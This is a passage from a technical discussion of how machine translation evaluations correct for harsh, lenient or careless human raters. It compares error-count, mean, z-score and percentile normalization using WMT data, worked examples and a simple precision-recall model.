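| Hard-to-understand passages | 0.659 | 0.496 |

The lower agreement comes from how they measured length. Evaluators inserted a symbol wherever the translation left something out, and the symbol counted as a word. In one sentence, all four evaluators marked two errors, but one evaluator marked one of them as an omission, so that evaluator's version had six words instead of five. This gave an error rate of 33 percent for that evaluator and 40 percent for the others. Popović and Belz say that both measures lead to the same conclusions if the number of words cannot differ between annotators. Dividing by the length of the source text would meet that condition.

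Dividing the number of errors of one type by the evaluator's total number of errors often lowered agreement further. In one short sentence, two evaluators marked the same mistranslation, but one also marked a wrong verb form. The mistranslation made up 50 percent of that evaluator's errors and 100 percent of the other's.

For error-count normalization, the choice between segments and words matters only if the evaluator does the two steps separately. The repaired factor, A / a_r, doesn't include segment or word counts, so raters with long and short documents get the same factor if their average penalty per error is the same.

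Riley and colleagues cite Popović and Belz as evidence that raw error counts give the most reliable estimates. But Popović and Belz were asking how to measure agreement, not which raters to trust, so their finding only indirectly supports weighting raters. They also call the total number of errors subjective because annotators often perceive different numbers of errors in the same text. Riley and colleagues interpret this variation as a difference in recall. If it partly reflects taste or marking habits, error-count normalization gives extra weight to the raters who object most often.

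## Standardizing by each rater's mean and spread

Error-count normalization needs marked errors, so an evaluator cannot use it when raters only move a slider. Z-score normalization works with any numerical scores. It subtracts the rater's mean from each score and divides the result by the rater's spread:

z = (x - m_r) / s_r

Here x is the original score, m_r is the rater's mean and s_r is the standard deviation of the rater's scores. A z-score of 1.5 means the score is 1.5 standard deviations above that rater's mean. After the conversion, every rater's scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

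In the example with raters H and L, the scores become:

| Rater | Mean | Spread | P, segment 1 | P, segment 2 | Q, segment 1 | Q, segment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 7 | 2.24 | -0.45 | 1.34 | -1.34 | 0.45 |
| L | 1 | 0.71 | -1.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |

P averages -0.13 and Q averages +0.13 on the new scale. The scores are still penalty points, so P is better because its average is lower.

If raters score all systems equally often, subtracting each rater's mean does not change the ranking, and each rater's weight is share_r / s_r. L's weight is therefore 3.2 times H's, compared with 1.75 times under error-count normalization and seven times under mean normalization. P needs a ratio above two to win.

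### How WMT came to rank systems by z-scores

WMT has adjusted for harsh and lenient judges since its first human evaluation. In 2006, judges rated translations from 1 to 5 for fluency and adequacy, which is how much of the original meaning the translation kept. In *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, Koehn and Monz (2006) report that the judges' average adequacy scores ranged from 2.56 to 4.13. Judges did not rate systems from their own institutions, so a harsh judge could hurt some systems more than others. Koehn and Monz therefore added 3 minus the judge's average to each score, which gave every judge a mean of 3. They did not divide by the spread, and they had too few judgments to test whether the adjustment improved agreement.

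Evaluators began dividing by each rater's spread when they adopted the slider. In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) chose a continuous scale for crowdworkers' fluency ratings, partly because they thought standardized scores could not be used with a five-point scale. Agreement between raters, measured by kappa, rose by up to 0.144. Kappa is 0 when raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The gain reflects both standardization and the removal of unreliable raters, so it does not show the effect of standardization alone.

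In their later paper on crowd evaluation, Graham and colleagues gave two reasons for standardizing. Some workers rate everything high or low, and some use the full scale while others stay near its center. WMT standardized scores in this way when it adopted Direct Assessment in 2017, after a trial the year before. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, reconstructed the calculation behind the official rankings from 2018 to 2020:

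1. Remove batches of work that failed the quality checks, then remove any rater whose scores have a standard deviation of zero.
2. Compute each remaining rater's mean and standard deviation from all their scores, including those for test items such as deliberately damaged translations.
3. Convert the scores to z-scores and set the test items aside, except for repeated translations.
4. Average the scores of any translation that has more than one, so that it doesn't count extra.
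5. Average each system's scores and rank the systems by the result.

Raters with zero spread must be excluded because the formula would divide by zero. This loses little information, since a rater who gives every translation the same score doesn't distinguish between systems. But the rule doesn't exclude raters whose scores are almost identical. If a rater gives 99 translations a score of 85 and one a score of 86, the spread is 0.0995 and the 86 gets a z-score of almost 10. WMT's quality checks would probably catch such an extreme case. Graham and colleagues also looked for long runs of nearly identical scores when deciding which workers were gaming the task.

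Including the damaged test translations in the spread can give more weight to raters who penalize damage less. In one of the 2020 data sets that Knowles analyzed, about one score in eight was for a damaged translation. Suppose two raters both average 80 on the real translations, with a spread of 10, and damaged ones make up 12 percent of their work. The first rater gives every damaged translation 10 points, and the second gives each one 60. Their overall spreads are then 24.6 and 11.4, so the second rater's scores count 2.2 times as much when the real systems are compared. An evaluator can avoid this by computing the spread from real translations only.

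### When a difference in spread is more than a habit

Besides its assumption about means, z-score normalization assumes that all raters would show the same spread on the same material, so that any difference in spread comes from rating habits. Knowles illustrates the method with a lenient and a harsh rater whose scores have different means but the same standard deviation. Subtracting each rater's mean would be enough in that case, because dividing both sets of scores by the same number doesn't make them more comparable.

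Dividing by each rater's standard deviation helps when raters see the same differences in quality but move the slider by different amounts. If one rater gives good translations 90 and bad ones 50, while another gives the same translations 75 and 65, their z-scores are identical. Without this division, the first rater's view would count four times as much as the second's.

But a rater can also have a wide spread because they notice more. Someone who catches a serious mistranslation will score that segment much worse than the segments around it, while someone who misses it will score them all about the same. Dividing by the spread reduces the weight of the rater who clearly separates good segments from bad ones and increases the weight of the rater who barely does.

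The careful and careless raters from the section on mean normalization, who marked 2.2 and 0.1 minor errors per segment, show how large this effect can be in MQM. If errors fall on segments at random, each rater's spread is the square root of their mean, or about 1.48 and 0.32. Each mark by the careless rater then counts 4.7 times as much as one by the careful rater. That ratio is between the 1 of raw scores and the 22 of mean normalization, and P wins, as it did on the raw scores. The ratio would be higher if errors clustered in difficult segments, because clustering widens the careful rater's spread more.

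If two raters find the same errors and one calls them all major while the other calls them all minor, z-scoring makes their scores identical, as mean normalization does.

### Raters who scored the same translations

Measuring how much raters differ in spread requires having them score the same material. WMT did this in 2022 for six language pairs by giving each rater a calibration set of up to 100 segments. All raters for a language pair scored the same translations in the same order, on a slider from 0 to 100 with seven tick marks. Knowles and Lo (2024) analyzed the results in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*.

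One English-Japanese rater never gave a score below 52, while most of the others gave some scores below 25. Knowles and Lo call this the kind of problem z-scores are meant to solve, provided the rater's scores correlate well with everyone else's.

Another rater used an even narrower range:

| Score | Segments |
|---|---|
| 83 | 2 |
| 84 | 18 |
| 85 | 51 |
| 86 | 27 |
| 87 | 2 |

The mean of these 100 scores is 85.09 and the standard deviation is about 0.78, so one point equals 1.3 standard deviations. A score of 83 becomes a z-score of -2.7, which looks severe, although one point was about six pixels wide on the slider used in 2013.

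A third rater scored in steps, giving 53 scores between 98 and 100, 31 between 66 and 69, and 14 between 31 and 34, plus a 41 and a 49. They used only 13 distinct values, most of them near tick marks. In earlier years, when the slider was marked at the quarters, raters who scored in steps tended to stay near those marks instead. So the interface causes some of the differences between raters.

Based on these ranges, the rater who worked in steps has a spread of about 24 points. A one-point difference from the rater who stayed between 83 and 87 would therefore count as much as a 31-point difference from the rater who worked in steps. For comparison, WMT's evaluation of automatic metrics has required a gap of 25 points before treating one translation as better than another.

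This stretching is right if the narrow rater was measuring quality carefully on a small part of the scale. If the rater just left the slider in about the same place each time, it turns small accidental movements into large differences in score. We can't tell which is true from one rater's scores. Knowles and Lo inspected the score distributions and found that raters tend to keep the same range and shape in their later work, so spread is a fairly stable property of a rater. This stability doesn't show that spread is only a habit, since a careful rater may be careful every time.

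### Why rescaling cannot make raters agree

Correlations between raters give a better idea of whether they are measuring the same thing. Knowles and Lo computed rank correlations for every pair of raters on the calibration sets. A value of 1 means two raters put the segments in the same order, and 0 means their orders are unrelated.

| Language pair | Raters | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
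| English-Czech | 16 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| English-German | 14 | -0.19 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| English-Croatian | 13 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| English-Japanese | 17 | -0.10 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| English-Chinese | 8 | -0.10 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| Chinese-English | 12 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

The negative values are small enough that they may reflect no relationship. The lowest English-Japanese value is between the rater who never went below 52 and the rater who used 13 distinct values. So the rater who looked like the perfect candidate for standardization did not agree with at least one colleague about which translations were better, and changing the scale would not fix that.

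A z-score is a linear function of the original score. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive one preserves the order of a rater's segments and the relative distances between them, so the correlation between any two raters does not change. Standardization can still raise kappa, as in the 2013 study, because two raters who agree about the order of translations may give a translation the same category more often once their means and spreads match.

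A simple model shows roughly how much noise the z-scores contain. Suppose each rater's score is a linear function of the true quality plus independent random error, and all raters' scores have the same correlation ρ with the true quality. The correlation between two raters is then ρ². If that correlation is 0.25, each rater has a correlation of 0.5 with the true quality, and three quarters of the variance in their z-scores is noise. Averaging over many segments removes much of this noise, so evaluations can produce useful system rankings even when raters disagree about single segments.

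However, z-score normalization gives every rater's scores a standard deviation of 1, whether the variation comes from good judgment or from chance. A rater who moves the slider at random therefore adds as much variation to the normalized scores as anyone else, even if their raw scores stayed within a narrow range and would have done little harm.

Standardization also leaves the shape of each rater's distribution unchanged. Among the English-Japanese raters, one gave most scores near the two ends of the scale, while another gave many high scores and few low ones. If a rater gives half of all translations 95 and the other half 20, each 20 becomes a z-score of -1. If a second rater gives 90 percent of the translations 95 and 10 percent 20, each 20 becomes -3. Both raters have the same mean and spread after standardization, but a 20 from the second counts against a system three times as much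 as a 20 from the first, measured from each rater's average.

The shape of a distribution is not a reliable sign of disagreement, though. The two English-Japanese raters just described had the highest rank correlation of any pair in their group, at 0.69.

### Many zeros and a few large penalties

MQM scores are especially awkward to standardize because they are skewed. Good translations often get zero points, most others get a few, and an occasional garbled segment gets 25. The standard deviation depends on each score's squared distance from the mean, so a few bad segments can account for most of it.

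Suppose raters J and K score the same 100 segments and agree on 99. On the remaining segment, J marks one major error, while K finds the whole text too garbled to annotate and marks it as a non-translation.

| Rater | 0 points | 1 point | 5 points | 25 points | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.49 |
| K | 70 | 20 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.81 |

That one decision nearly doubles K's spread, so K's other marks count only 53 percent as much as the same marks by J. Mean normalization would reduce K's weight much less, to 78 percent of J's. The effect shrinks in a larger evaluation. If both raters score 1,000 segments with the same proportions and again disagree about one, z-score normalization lowers K's weight by about 11 percent.

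Dividing by the spread doesn't fully correct for the large penalty either. The garbled segment gets a z-score of 8.6 from K and 2.9 from J, so K's rating of it still counts three times as much as J's, while K's ratings of the other 99 segments count about half as much as J's.

Even without a non-translation, rare errors account for most of the variance. J's ten segments with a major error account for 84 percent of it. If J's sample had happened to include only five such segments, J's spread would have been considerably smaller, and standardizing would have given all of J's marks more weight.

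Bad systems make this worse. Suppose we add the garbled system R to the example, and both raters give each of its two segments 25 points. H's spread rises to 8.7 and L's to 11.3. L's spread is now larger because L's other scores are close to zero, farther from 25 than H's are. L's view of P and Q therefore counts less than H's, whereas without R it counted 3.2 times as much. Q wins again, as it did when R was added under mean normalization.

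### Scores without a unit

An MQM average of 1.2 means 1.2 penalty points per segment, but a z-score average of 0.2 means only that raters scored the system somewhat above their own averages for the material they saw. The z-scores would be the same whether all systems in an evaluation were excellent or all were terrible.

Behzad, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *ELQA*, provide a good illustration because they print both kinds of average. Six evaluators rated answers to questions about English from 1 to 5, once for being well formed and once for being correct and complete. Behzad and colleagues standardized each evaluator's scores separately for the two criteria. Three of the five sources of answers were:

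| Source of answers | Well formed: average | Well formed: z | Correct: average | Correct: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human answer | 4.83 | 0.34 | 4.49 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3 with a few examples | 4.84 | 0.35 | 3.70 | 0.16 |
| T5-xxl | 3.89 | -0.76 | 2.25 | -0.74 |

The original averages show that T5-xxl, an older language model, gave answers that were fairly well formed but often wrong. Its z-scores on the two criteria are almost the same, so the z-scores alone don't show this difference.

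Readers can't make this check in *TANGOFLUX* (Hung, Majumder and colleagues, 2024). People rated computer-generated sounds from 0 to 100, but the paper's table of human ratings gives z-scores, ranks and another relative measure, with no averages on the original scale. Its system has the best z-score for sound quality, 0.25, against -0.30 for the worst. These scores show which system listeners preferred, but not whether they thought any of them sounded good.

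An evaluator can put z-scores back on a familiar scale by multiplying them by the standard deviation of the whole study and adding the study mean. In the example with H and L, the standard deviation is 3.43 and the mean is 4, so P would get 3.55 points and Q 4.45. The ranking stays the same, but the new numbers are not real penalty points. For example, the segment in which L found no errors would score -0.85. It is simpler to publish the raw averages next to the standardized ones, as Graham and colleagues did.

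### Medians and percentiles

Knowles and Lo mention the median and interquartile range as an alternative to the mean and standard deviation. The interquartile range is the distance between the scores one quarter and three quarters of the way up a rater's sorted list. Extreme values hardly affect the median or the interquartile range. J and K both have a median of 0 and an interquartile range of 1, so their weights are equal and K's non-translation mark no longer weakens K's other marks.

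Dividing by the interquartile range works only if enough segments contain errors. If more than three quarters of a rater's segments score zero, the range is zero and the evaluator cannot divide by it. This always happens when a rater finds one error per ten segments. The method is therefore a poor fit for MQM evaluations of very good systems.

Dividing by the interquartile range instead of the standard deviation doesn't solve the problem of narrow ranges on a slider either. The interquartile range is 1 for the rater who stayed between 83 and 87, and about 32 for the rater who worked in steps, so one point from the first rater would still count about as much as 32 from the second. That ratio is almost the same as with standard deviations, because a few extreme scores didn't cause the imbalance.

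Using percentiles goes further, because it changes the shape of the distribution as well. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonEdit*, used them for ratings of critiques that AI models had written about edited images. Trained raters scored nearly 114,000 critiques from 1 to 5 for logic, accuracy and usefulness. The researchers dropped one of the five raters, who gave mostly high scores with negligible variance, and converted the other four raters' scores as follows:

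1. For each rater and each possible score, find the share of that rater's scores that are lower.
2. Add half the share of scores that are equal. This gives the score's percentile for that rater.
3. Average the percentiles that the different raters gave to the same critique.
4. Convert the average to the corresponding value on a normal distribution, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1.

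Suppose a lenient rater gives 60 percent of the critiques a 5, 30 percent a 4 and 10 percent a 3. A 5 from this rater has a percentile of 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. A harsh rater gives only 10 percent a 5 and 30 percent a 4, so a 4 from this rater has a percentile of 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. The harsh rater's 4 ranks slightly above the lenient rater's 5. A critique that received both scores has an average percentile of 0.725 and a final value of 0.60.

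Chen and colleagues chose percentiles because the ratings did not follow a normal distribution, which they say standard z-scores require. The z-score formula does not require normality, but equal z-scores from two raters mean the same thing only if the raters' ratings have similarly shaped distributions. They also wanted continuous values for training an automatic judge. In tests that left out one rater at a time, they found percentiles "slightly superior" to raw scores and z-scores. The benefit may have been small because their raters already agreed well about the order of the critiques. The tests measured agreement on individual critiques, so they provide little evidence about which method ranks competing systems best.

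Percentiles require a stronger assumption than z-scores. On equal material, raters must give the same share of good, middling and bad scores, as well as have the same mean and spread. When one rater scores both systems, percentiles can also reverse that rater's preference, which none of the linear corrections can do. Suppose a rater gives P's three segments 5, 5 and 1, and all three of Q's segments a 4. Q has the better average, 4 against 3.67. But a 5 becomes a percentile of 0.83, a 4 becomes 0.42 and a 1 becomes 0.08, so P now wins by 0.58 to 0.42. The 1 was a strong objection to P, but the conversion kept only its rank as the lowest of the six scores.

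In MQM, using percentiles would discard much of the information about error severity that the penalty points carry. J's segments with 0, 1 and 5 points would have percentiles of 0.35, 0.80 and 0.95. The step from a clean segment to one with a minor error would be three times as large as the step from a minor to a major error, whereas in the original scoring it is a quarter as large.

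## What happens when raters differ in precision and recall

Raters can mark different numbers of errors because their recall differs or because their precision does, and the right rater weights depend on which it is. A simple model shows which weights would rank two systems most reliably in each case. The calculation is an illustration, not a published result.

### The best weights in a simple model

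The model makes four assumptions:

1. Every error costs one point.
2. Every rater scores the same number of segments from both systems, and different raters score different documents of similar difficulty.
3. False marks fall equally on both systems.
4. The number of marks varies by chance as a Poisson count, so its variance equals its expected value.

Suppose a rater has recall r and is expected to make E marks in the two systems together. False marks add the same expected number to each system and cancel out, so the rater sees r times the true difference, G. The variances of the two counts add up, so the difference has variance E. If w is the factor that multiplies a rater's counts, the combined result has this signal-to-noise ratio:

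(sum over raters of w × r × G) / square root of (sum over raters of w² × E)

At a ratio of 2, the better system wins about 98 percent of the time.

Slightly raising one rater's weight, w, increases the signal in proportion to r and the variance of the noise in proportion to w × E. If r / (w × E) were larger for one rater than for another, moving weight to the first would improve the result. At the best weights, this ratio must therefore be the same for every rater, so w is proportional to r / E.

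If each rater's segments contain T real errors on average, a rater's precision is r × T / E. T is the same for all raters, so the best weight on raw counts is proportional to precision. A rater who misses many errors but invents none should get the same weight per mark as a thorough one, because the low count already limits their influence. A rater who invents half of their marks should get half that weight.

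Each correction is right under a different condition:

- Error-count normalization leaves the counts unchanged when every error costs one point. It is best when all raters have the same precision and only recall varies.
- Mean normalization gives weights proportional to 1 / E. It is best when all raters have the same recall and only precision varies.
- Z-score normalization gives weights proportional to 1 / √E, between the other two. It is best when recall grows with the square root of the number of marks, so that a rater with four times as many marks finds twice as many real errors.

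### Four pairs of raters

Suppose each rater's segments contain 60 real errors in P's translations and 40 in Q's, so Q has 20 fewer. One rater has a recall of 0.8, the other 0.4, and neither makes false marks. The first is expected to mark 48 errors in P and 32 in Q, and the second 24 and 16. Adding the two raters' counts gives an expected difference of 24 with a variance of 120, for a signal-to-noise ratio of 24 / √120 = 2.19.

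Mean normalization doubles the second rater's counts relative to the first's. The difference rises to 16 + 16 = 32, but doubling a count quadruples its variance, so the total variance rises to 80 + 4 × 40 = 240. The ratio falls to 32/√240 ≈ 2.07. The table repeats the calculation for three other pairs.

| Raters | Expected marks | Error-count | Mean | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 0.8 and 0.4, no false marks | 80 and 40 | 2.19 | 2.07 | 2.16 |
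| Recall 0.8 for both, the second adds 80 false marks | 80 and 160 | 2.07 | 2.19 | 2.16 |
| Recall 0.8 and 0.1, no false marks | 80 and 10 | 1.90 | 1.19 | 1.71 |
| Recall 0.8 with 80 false marks, recall 0.4 with none | 160 and 40 | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.79 |

In each of the first two pairs, one rater makes twice as many marks as the other. The extra marks are correct in the first pair and false in the second, but the counts alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

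In the third pair, the careful rater alone would reach a ratio of 1.79. Adding the careless rater's raw counts improves this to 1.90, because even a few correct marks contain some information. Mean normalization multiplies those few marks by eight and reduces the ratio to 1.19, which raises the chance of picking the wrong system from about 3 percent to about 12 percent. Z-scores also do slightly worse than the careful rater alone.

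### What the wrong choice costs

The signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of segments, so squaring the loss in the ratio shows how much of the data poorly chosen weights waste. When two raters differ only in recall or only in precision, the loss depends on how many times more marks one makes than the other. The "wrong correction" in this table is mean normalization if recall varies and error-count normalization if precision varies.

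| Ratio of the raters' marks | Data wasted by z-scores | Data wasted by the wrong correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.4% | 2% |
| 2 | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 13% | 44% |
| 8 | 19% | 60% |

A ratio of 1.3 matches the two similarly trained annotators in Klubička and colleagues' Croatian study, for whom the choice would hardly matter.

The first two groups that Popov and colleagues compared differed by a ratio of about 5, and at that ratio the wrong correction would waste almost half the work.

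An evaluator who doesn't know whether recall or precision causes the difference between raters can limit the loss of data by using z-scores. With two raters, z-scores never waste more than half the data, however much the raters' counts differ, while the wrong correction can waste nearly all of it. This advantage depends on a rater's spread following their number of marks, as it does in the model, but in real MQM scores a single garbled segment can inflate the spread.

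### Where the model breaks

If two raters score the same segments, their counts are no longer independent, because both depend on the same real errors. If the raters miss errors independently of each other, the best weight for each rater's marks becomes proportional to precision / (1 - precision × recall). For example, if neither rater makes false marks and their recalls are 0.8 and 0.4, each of the thorough rater's marks should count three times as much as each of the other's, because the thorough rater has already found most of the errors the other marks. None of the three corrections gives a thorough rater extra weight per mark.

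The best weights shift the other way when documents differ in how hard they are for one system relative to the other. Difficulty that affects both systems equally largely cancels out when the same rater scores both versions, but one system may do unusually badly on some documents. Suppose the true difference between the systems averages 20 errors, with a standard deviation of 10 across the raters' sets of documents. For the pair with recalls of 0.8 and 0.4, z-scores now give 1.71, slightly ahead of error-count normalization at 1.70 and mean normalization at 1.67. If this variation is much larger than the chance variation in the marks, mean normalization becomes best, because both raters' results are then equally uncertain relative to their size.

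Severities add another source of noise. Suppose two raters find the same errors, but one calls them all minor and the other calls a random half of them major. The second rater's points average three times the first's but vary by more than three times as much, so the best weight for them is 3/13, or 0.23, of the weight on the first rater's points. Mean and error-count normalization both give 0.33, and z-scores give 0.28. If the severities are informative, the second rater should get more weight than 0.23. Rater H's preference for Q, for example, depends entirely on severity, which the model does not account for.

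The most serious problem arises when false marks fall on one system's style. Suppose a rater with a recall of 0.8 dislikes Q's phrasing and adds 20 false marks to Q only. On average, this rater will mark 48 errors in P and 52 in Q, and so prefer P, the worse system. If every rater shares this dislike, Q loses under any set of weights, and collecting more segments only makes the wrong result look more certain.

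Such marks could easily affect real rankings. The professional translators in Popov and colleagues' third group also scored accuracy and fluency separately. Of the eight systems, Claude 3.5 came second for accuracy and fifth for fluency, while Yandex's system came sixth for accuracy and third for fluency. Fluency errors were the most common kind, making up about two of the average 4.7 marks per segment. A rater who marks personal taste as a fluency error would therefore probably hurt Claude 3.5 more than Yandex.

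Software can give all raters the same bias. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) gave raters translations in which a tool based on GPT-4 had already marked likely errors. A GPT-4 translation system ranked first, and the researchers warn that their method favors systems built on the same model as the tool.

### What raters do with each other's marks

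The case for error-count normalization depends on expert raters having high precision and variable recall, as Riley and colleagues believe they do. Their later re-annotation study is the most detailed test of this belief. They used news translations from WMT's 2023 evaluation, which three professional raters had marked independently. For each document, one randomly chosen rater revised their own marks, and the other two revised each other's.

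| Share of the original marks | Chinese-English, own | Chinese-English, colleague's | English-German, own | English-German, colleague's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10.9% | 25.3% | 10.2% | 20.9% |
| Changed | 7.8% | 12.8% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Kept unchanged | 81.3% | 61.9% | 83.4% | 67.3% |
| New marks added | 30.1% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 54.6% |

If the revised version were complete and correct, these figures would give the precision and recall of the first pass. Measured against their own revisions, raters had a precision of about 90 percent and a recall of 75 percent in Chinese-English and 69 percent in English-German. Measured against a colleague's revisions, their precision was 75 to 79 percent and their recall 56 to 59 percent. In both comparisons, raters missed more errors than they falsely marked.

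However, a deletion shows only that a colleague disagreed with the mark. Nobody checked whether the deleted marks were wrong, and the colleague may have had different taste or overlooked a real problem. Raters deleted 10 percent of their own marks, but this may understate how many were false, because someone who misunderstands a grammar rule will probably make the same mistake twice.

Riley and colleagues tested whether raters would accept whatever marks they were given by planting false errors at random among the marks of the rater who had found the most errors. Raters deleted 82 percent of the false errors in Chinese-English and 71 percent in English-German, changed about 5 percent, and kept 13 and 25 percent unchanged, respectively. The averages for kept errors are higher than the typical rater's figures because a few raters kept many, including one who kept 79 percent.

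These results suggest that deletions can also understate the number of false marks. If raters delete a colleague's ordinary false marks as often as they deleted the planted ones, and never delete a correct mark, then the share of false marks is 25.3 / 82.3, or 31 percent, in Chinese-English and 20.9 / 70.8, or 30 percent, in English-German. Precision would be about 70 percent. Raters surely delete some correct marks, which would make true precision higher, but ordinary false marks are probably harder to recognize than randomly placed ones, which would make it lower.

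The added marks seem to be mostly real errors. Riley and colleagues compared raters who had not seen each other's work, using a score from 0 to 1 for how well their marks match character by character. After both sides had done a second pass, the score rose from 0.31 to as much as 0.37 in Chinese-English and from 0.32 to 0.39 in English-German. Raters also agreed more often about which of two translations was better. Agreement remained low, but it would be unlikely to rise if the new marks were mostly arbitrary.

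The study therefore supports the belief that professional raters have higher precision than recall. But the best weights depend on how much precision and recall each vary between raters, which the averages in the table don't show. One rater kept most of the planted errors, which suggests that precision varies too, but that test covered only one document per language pair.

Even so, there is a good argument for error-count normalization over mean normalization for professional raters. If raters have equal recall and their precision ranges from 50 to 100 percent, the number of marks they make differs by at most a factor of two, and treating all marks alike wastes at most 11 percent of two raters' data. Recall can differ much more than that, and when it does, mean normalization wastes much more of the data.

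### Planted errors and overlapping marks

Researchers can measure recall directly by planting real errors. In the GPT-4 experiment, Zouhar and colleagues inserted nonsense into some translations, producing sentences like "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never." Professional translators marked only 56 percent of these errors without AI help and 71 percent with the tool's suggestions, even though the researchers had kept the tool from marking the planted errors.

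These raters may have noticed more than they marked. Those without AI help gave the damaged version a worse overall score than the original 86 percent of the time. Because the score determines the ranking, a rater may see little point in marking every error. Recall measured from marks therefore depends on both what a rater notices and how seriously they take the marking.

The instructions and interface also affect how many errors raters mark. When Zouhar and colleagues tested clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a scale with fixed steps, raters marked 3.5 errors per segment instead of 2.8. In a larger experiment with other raters and systems, raters marked 1.9 when they saw one translation at a time and 1.3 to 1.6 when they saw several side by side. A rater's recall in one evaluation may therefore not hold in the next.

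Popov and colleagues tested precision and recall by checking how much different groups' marks overlapped. Their professional translators marked 90 percent of the errors that WMT's raters had marked, while WMT's raters marked only 21 percent of the errors the translators marked. If the translators were right, WMT's raters had high precision and very low recall, as the belief predicts.

The 90 percent figure is probably too high, though, because the calculation counts a segment as a complete match if WMT's raters marked nothing in it. At 0.65 marks per segment, about half of all segments would have no marks if errors fell at random. If the published figure is an average over segments, leaving those segments out would lower it to about 79 percent.

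The second group marked five times as many errors as WMT's raters, but with lower precision. The translators confirmed 65 percent of its marks. By that standard, a WMT rater's mark should count 1.2 to 1.4 times as much as one from the second group. Error-count normalization would weight the two equally if all errors carried the same penalty, while z-scores would give the WMT rater's mark about 2.3 times the weight and mean normalization about 5 times. Error-count normalization comes closest to that ratio, but the comparison assumes the translators were right. Even within the second group, where raters followed the same guidelines, only 59 percent of marks overlapped when two people marked the same segment.

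The belief in high precision is much weaker outside professional translation. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, had crowdworkers mark errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that AI models had written from data. The workers had passed a qualification test. The researchers then checked 108 of their marks:

| Verdict | Marks |
|---|---|
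| Correct | 49 |
| Partly correct | 4 |
| Real problem, wrong category | 17 |
| No error | 31 |
| Impossible to decide | 7 |

Only 45 percent of the marks were fully correct, but 65 percent pointed to at least a partly real problem. The second figure is the relevant one for weighting raters because an error count ignores categories.

Crowdworkers did worse in *Real-World Summarization*, where over half of the error marks that were checked were false. They compared short AI-written hotel highlights with the hotels' descriptions, and just 24 percent passed the attention checks. The problem was worse with longer descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers who could not quickly find a fact in the description marked it as an error. In such a task, hasty raters mark too many errors rather than too few, and error-count normalization would reward the raters who checked least.

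## When raters score different items

The corrections described so far estimate a rater's habits from the scores that the rater gave, but those scores also depend on what the rater had to judge. Suppose each score on a 0 to 100 slider is the sum of the system's quality, the ease of the text, the rater's leniency and random error. The mean of rater r is then:

m_r = leniency of r + average ease of r's texts + average quality of the systems r scored + average error

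Subtracting m_r is meant to remove the rater's leniency. It also removes the ease of the texts, which helps because a system shouldn't be penalized when its raters got hard documents. But the subtraction removes the average quality of the systems that the rater scored too, and system quality is what the evaluator wants to measure.

Knowles describes two raters, X and Y, who score entirely different sentences. Suppose X averages 75 and Y averages 65. X may be ten points more lenient, or X's translations may be ten points better. X could even be ten points harsher than Y, if X's translations are twenty points better. All three explanations fit the same scores, so no formula can distinguish them. The evaluator needs either some translations that both raters scored or an assumption, usually that both raters happened to receive equally good translations. That assumption is reasonable for raters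 with thousands of randomly assigned segments, but much less so for raters with one hundred.

The extreme case is a rater who sees only one system. If H had scored only P and L only Q in the running example, P would average 8 penalty points and Q 1.5. Mean normalization and z-scores would both produce a tie, whatever the quality of the systems, because both methods give the two raters the same mean. Error-count normalization has a different problem, because a rater who receives bad translations marks more errors, and the method adjusts for the high count as if it came from thoroughness.

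### How the rest of a batch changes a score

WMT's raters score segments in batches of about 100. For some evaluations, the organizers knew which batch a score came from but not who gave it, so they computed a separate mean and spread for each batch. Knowles shows the effect of normalizing by batch with batches of four scores, one of which is a 50.

| Other scores in the batch | Batch mean | z-score of the 50 |
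|---|---|---|
| 25, 50, 75 | 50 | 0 |
| 0, 25, 75 | 37.5 | 0.39 |
| 25, 75, 100 | 62.5 | -0.39 |

These z-scores use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of scores. The rater may have used the same standard in all three batches. The 0 could be for a deliberately damaged test translation, and the 100 could be for a good human translation.

WMT had adopted Direct Assessment partly to avoid this kind of problem. In its earlier method, raters ranked five translations of the same sentence, and a system could rank higher because its competitors were poor. In 2018, most batches of Direct Assessment contained the same proportion of translations from every system, so a harsh rater lowered every system's scores about equally, and all systems had about the same competitors.

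In 2019, WMT began showing raters whole documents for many language pairs. It pooled every system's version of every document and drew from the pool at random until a batch had up to 70 segments, then filled the rest of the batch with quality checks. An evaluation often had ten or more systems, and many documents were longer than ten segments, so a batch often could not include every system.

Knowles counted how often systems appeared together in the 2019 English-Lithuanian evaluation. Online-A and a Microsoft system called MSRA-MASS-c each appeared in 44 batches. The human translation, which scored well on nearly every document, was in 29 of the Microsoft system's batches but only 19 of Online-A's. If a batch holds seven documents of equal length and the human translation scores 15 points above the others, it raises the batch mean by about two points. Subtracting batch means would then lower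 the Microsoft system's score by about half a point relative to Online-A's, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two systems of nearly equal quality.

The problem is likely to grow as evaluations use longer texts, because a rater can score fewer of them in a session. Kocmi (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, reports that WMT now provides whole documents of several paragraphs.

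### Removing a system from the ranking

If z-scores corrected only for differences between raters, removing one system from an evaluation would leave the others in the same order. Knowles tested this on WMT rankings from 2018 to 2020, using 21 language pairs with single sentences and 25 with whole documents. Knowles removed all scores for certain translations, recomputed the z-scores and compared the order of the remaining systems with their original order.

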